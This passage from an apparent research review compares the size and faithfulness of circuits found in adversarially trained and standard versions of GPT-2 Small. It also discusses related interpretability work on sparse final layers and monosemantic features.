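| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit when the required faithfulness is low, and the robust model has the smaller one when it is high. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model needs 512 edges and the robust model needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000, while the robust model still needs 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 edges, about half of all it has, and the robust model needs 2,000.

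Elimadi doesn't count anything that scores below 85% as a circuit, because it reproduces the behaviour too poorly, and so gives little weight to the standard model's lead at 70%. That seems reasonable, since a circuit with no preference already scores about 50%. A high threshold also makes sense for anyone who wants to be sure an explanation leaves nothing important out.

But the edge counts exaggerate the difference. With 1,000 edges, the two circuits' faithfulness differs by only four percentage points. The standard model's faithfulness then hardly rises until 8,000 edges, so a slight change in the 90% threshold would change its edge count a lot. At 2,000 edges, its circuit misses the threshold by one point.

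The robust model's faithfulness also drops from 0.97 to 0.92 as its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 edges. The ranking ignores the sign of an edge's effect, so some added edges probably lower the score. If faithfulness had to stay above 0.95 at all larger circuit sizes too, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, so the difference between them would be a factor of two instead of eight.

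The method of finding circuits may also favour the robust model. Edge attribution patching relies on gradients, which predict the robust model's loss better than the standard model's. Its estimates might therefore be more accurate for the robust model, and it might find a smaller circuit there even if the smallest possible circuits in the two models are equally large. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the standard model's circuits are more faithful at sizes from 64 to 512 edges. Replacing edges one at a time in both models, without gradients, would show how much the bias matters.

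### How far the GPT-2 result extends

The result at high faithfulness held for all six robust versions, which needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%. However, Elimadi compared them all with the same standard model, so the six comparisons aren't independent. A second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, gave the same result at 90%. At 95%, the robust model in this pair needed 2,000 edges and the standard model needed 8,000, down from 16,000 for the first standard model. Elimadi didn't train several standard models with different random seeds, so we don't know how much their circuits vary by chance.

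The study is a preprint by a single author, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. It covers one small model, one method of adversarial training and one task. Both versions of the model perform that task with equal accuracy, but the accuracy is close to its maximum, which could hide differences in how strongly they prefer the right name. The study also doesn't show that the robust model would resist an attack made of ordinary words, because most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type.

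The robust model did worse on a second task. In a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour endings above 32. The score is the total probability of the later years minus that of the others. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and more robust versions generally scored lower. The robust model's circuit was again smaller at 95% faithfulness, with 2,000 edges compared with 8,000. But it reproduced a weaker behaviour, and Elimadi doesn't count this as evidence for the main claim.

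A circuit of 1,000 edges is too large for a person to take in at a glance. Wong and colleagues tested whether people understood their sparse layers better, but nobody has done the same for the robust model's circuit. The study shows that fewer connections can closely reproduce one behaviour, but the computation they perform could still be complicated.

### From simpler features to robustness

Some researchers have looked for the reverse effect, in which simpler features make a network more robust. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) studied monosemantic features, which each respond to only one kind of thing. Networks with such features were more robust to noisy inputs, wrong training labels and images from unfamiliar sources. Preserving these features while fine-tuning a network on a new task also reduced overfitting.

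This is evidence against the view that interpretable features must make a model less accurate. It is weaker evidence about adversarial attacks, because a network can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail after one gradient step.

### Explaining a different model

Even if robust training makes circuits smaller, the robust model's circuit doesn't necessarily show why the standard model gave a certain answer, because the two models have different weights. The two versions of GPT-2 Small agree on nearly all prompts in the main task, but they may arrive at their answers in different ways.

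Casper's proposal avoids this problem by replacing the original model with the more interpretable one, so people study the same model they rely on. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the replacement does worse. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary ImageNet network lost about two percentage points of accuracy when its final layer was made sparse, whereas the adversarially trained network with its original dense layer was about 13 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

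A simpler model can also suggest hypotheses to test on the original. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse final layer to a language model that detects toxic comments. Other researchers had trained that model not to treat mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer revealed that this training had overcorrected, and the model now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version classify 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The original model classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic, although the problem was hard to see in its own final layer.

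The researchers used the sparse layer's features to choose word substitutions that should change a film review's rating from positive to negative. This carried over less well, as the substitutions worked 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer but only 52.2% with the original one. These pairs of models also differ only in their final layer, while adversarial training changed every part of GPT-2 Small.

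Elimadi's robust and standard versions of the model have the same components and connections, so one could test directly whether an explanation of the robust version carries over to the standard one. The test would take the 1,000 edges that reproduce 91% of the robust model's behaviour, keep only those edges in the standard model, and measure how much of its behaviour they reproduce. If the result came close to the 87% that the standard model's own best 1,000 edges achieve, the robust model's circuit would be a useful guide to the standard one. Elimadi doesn't report such a test.
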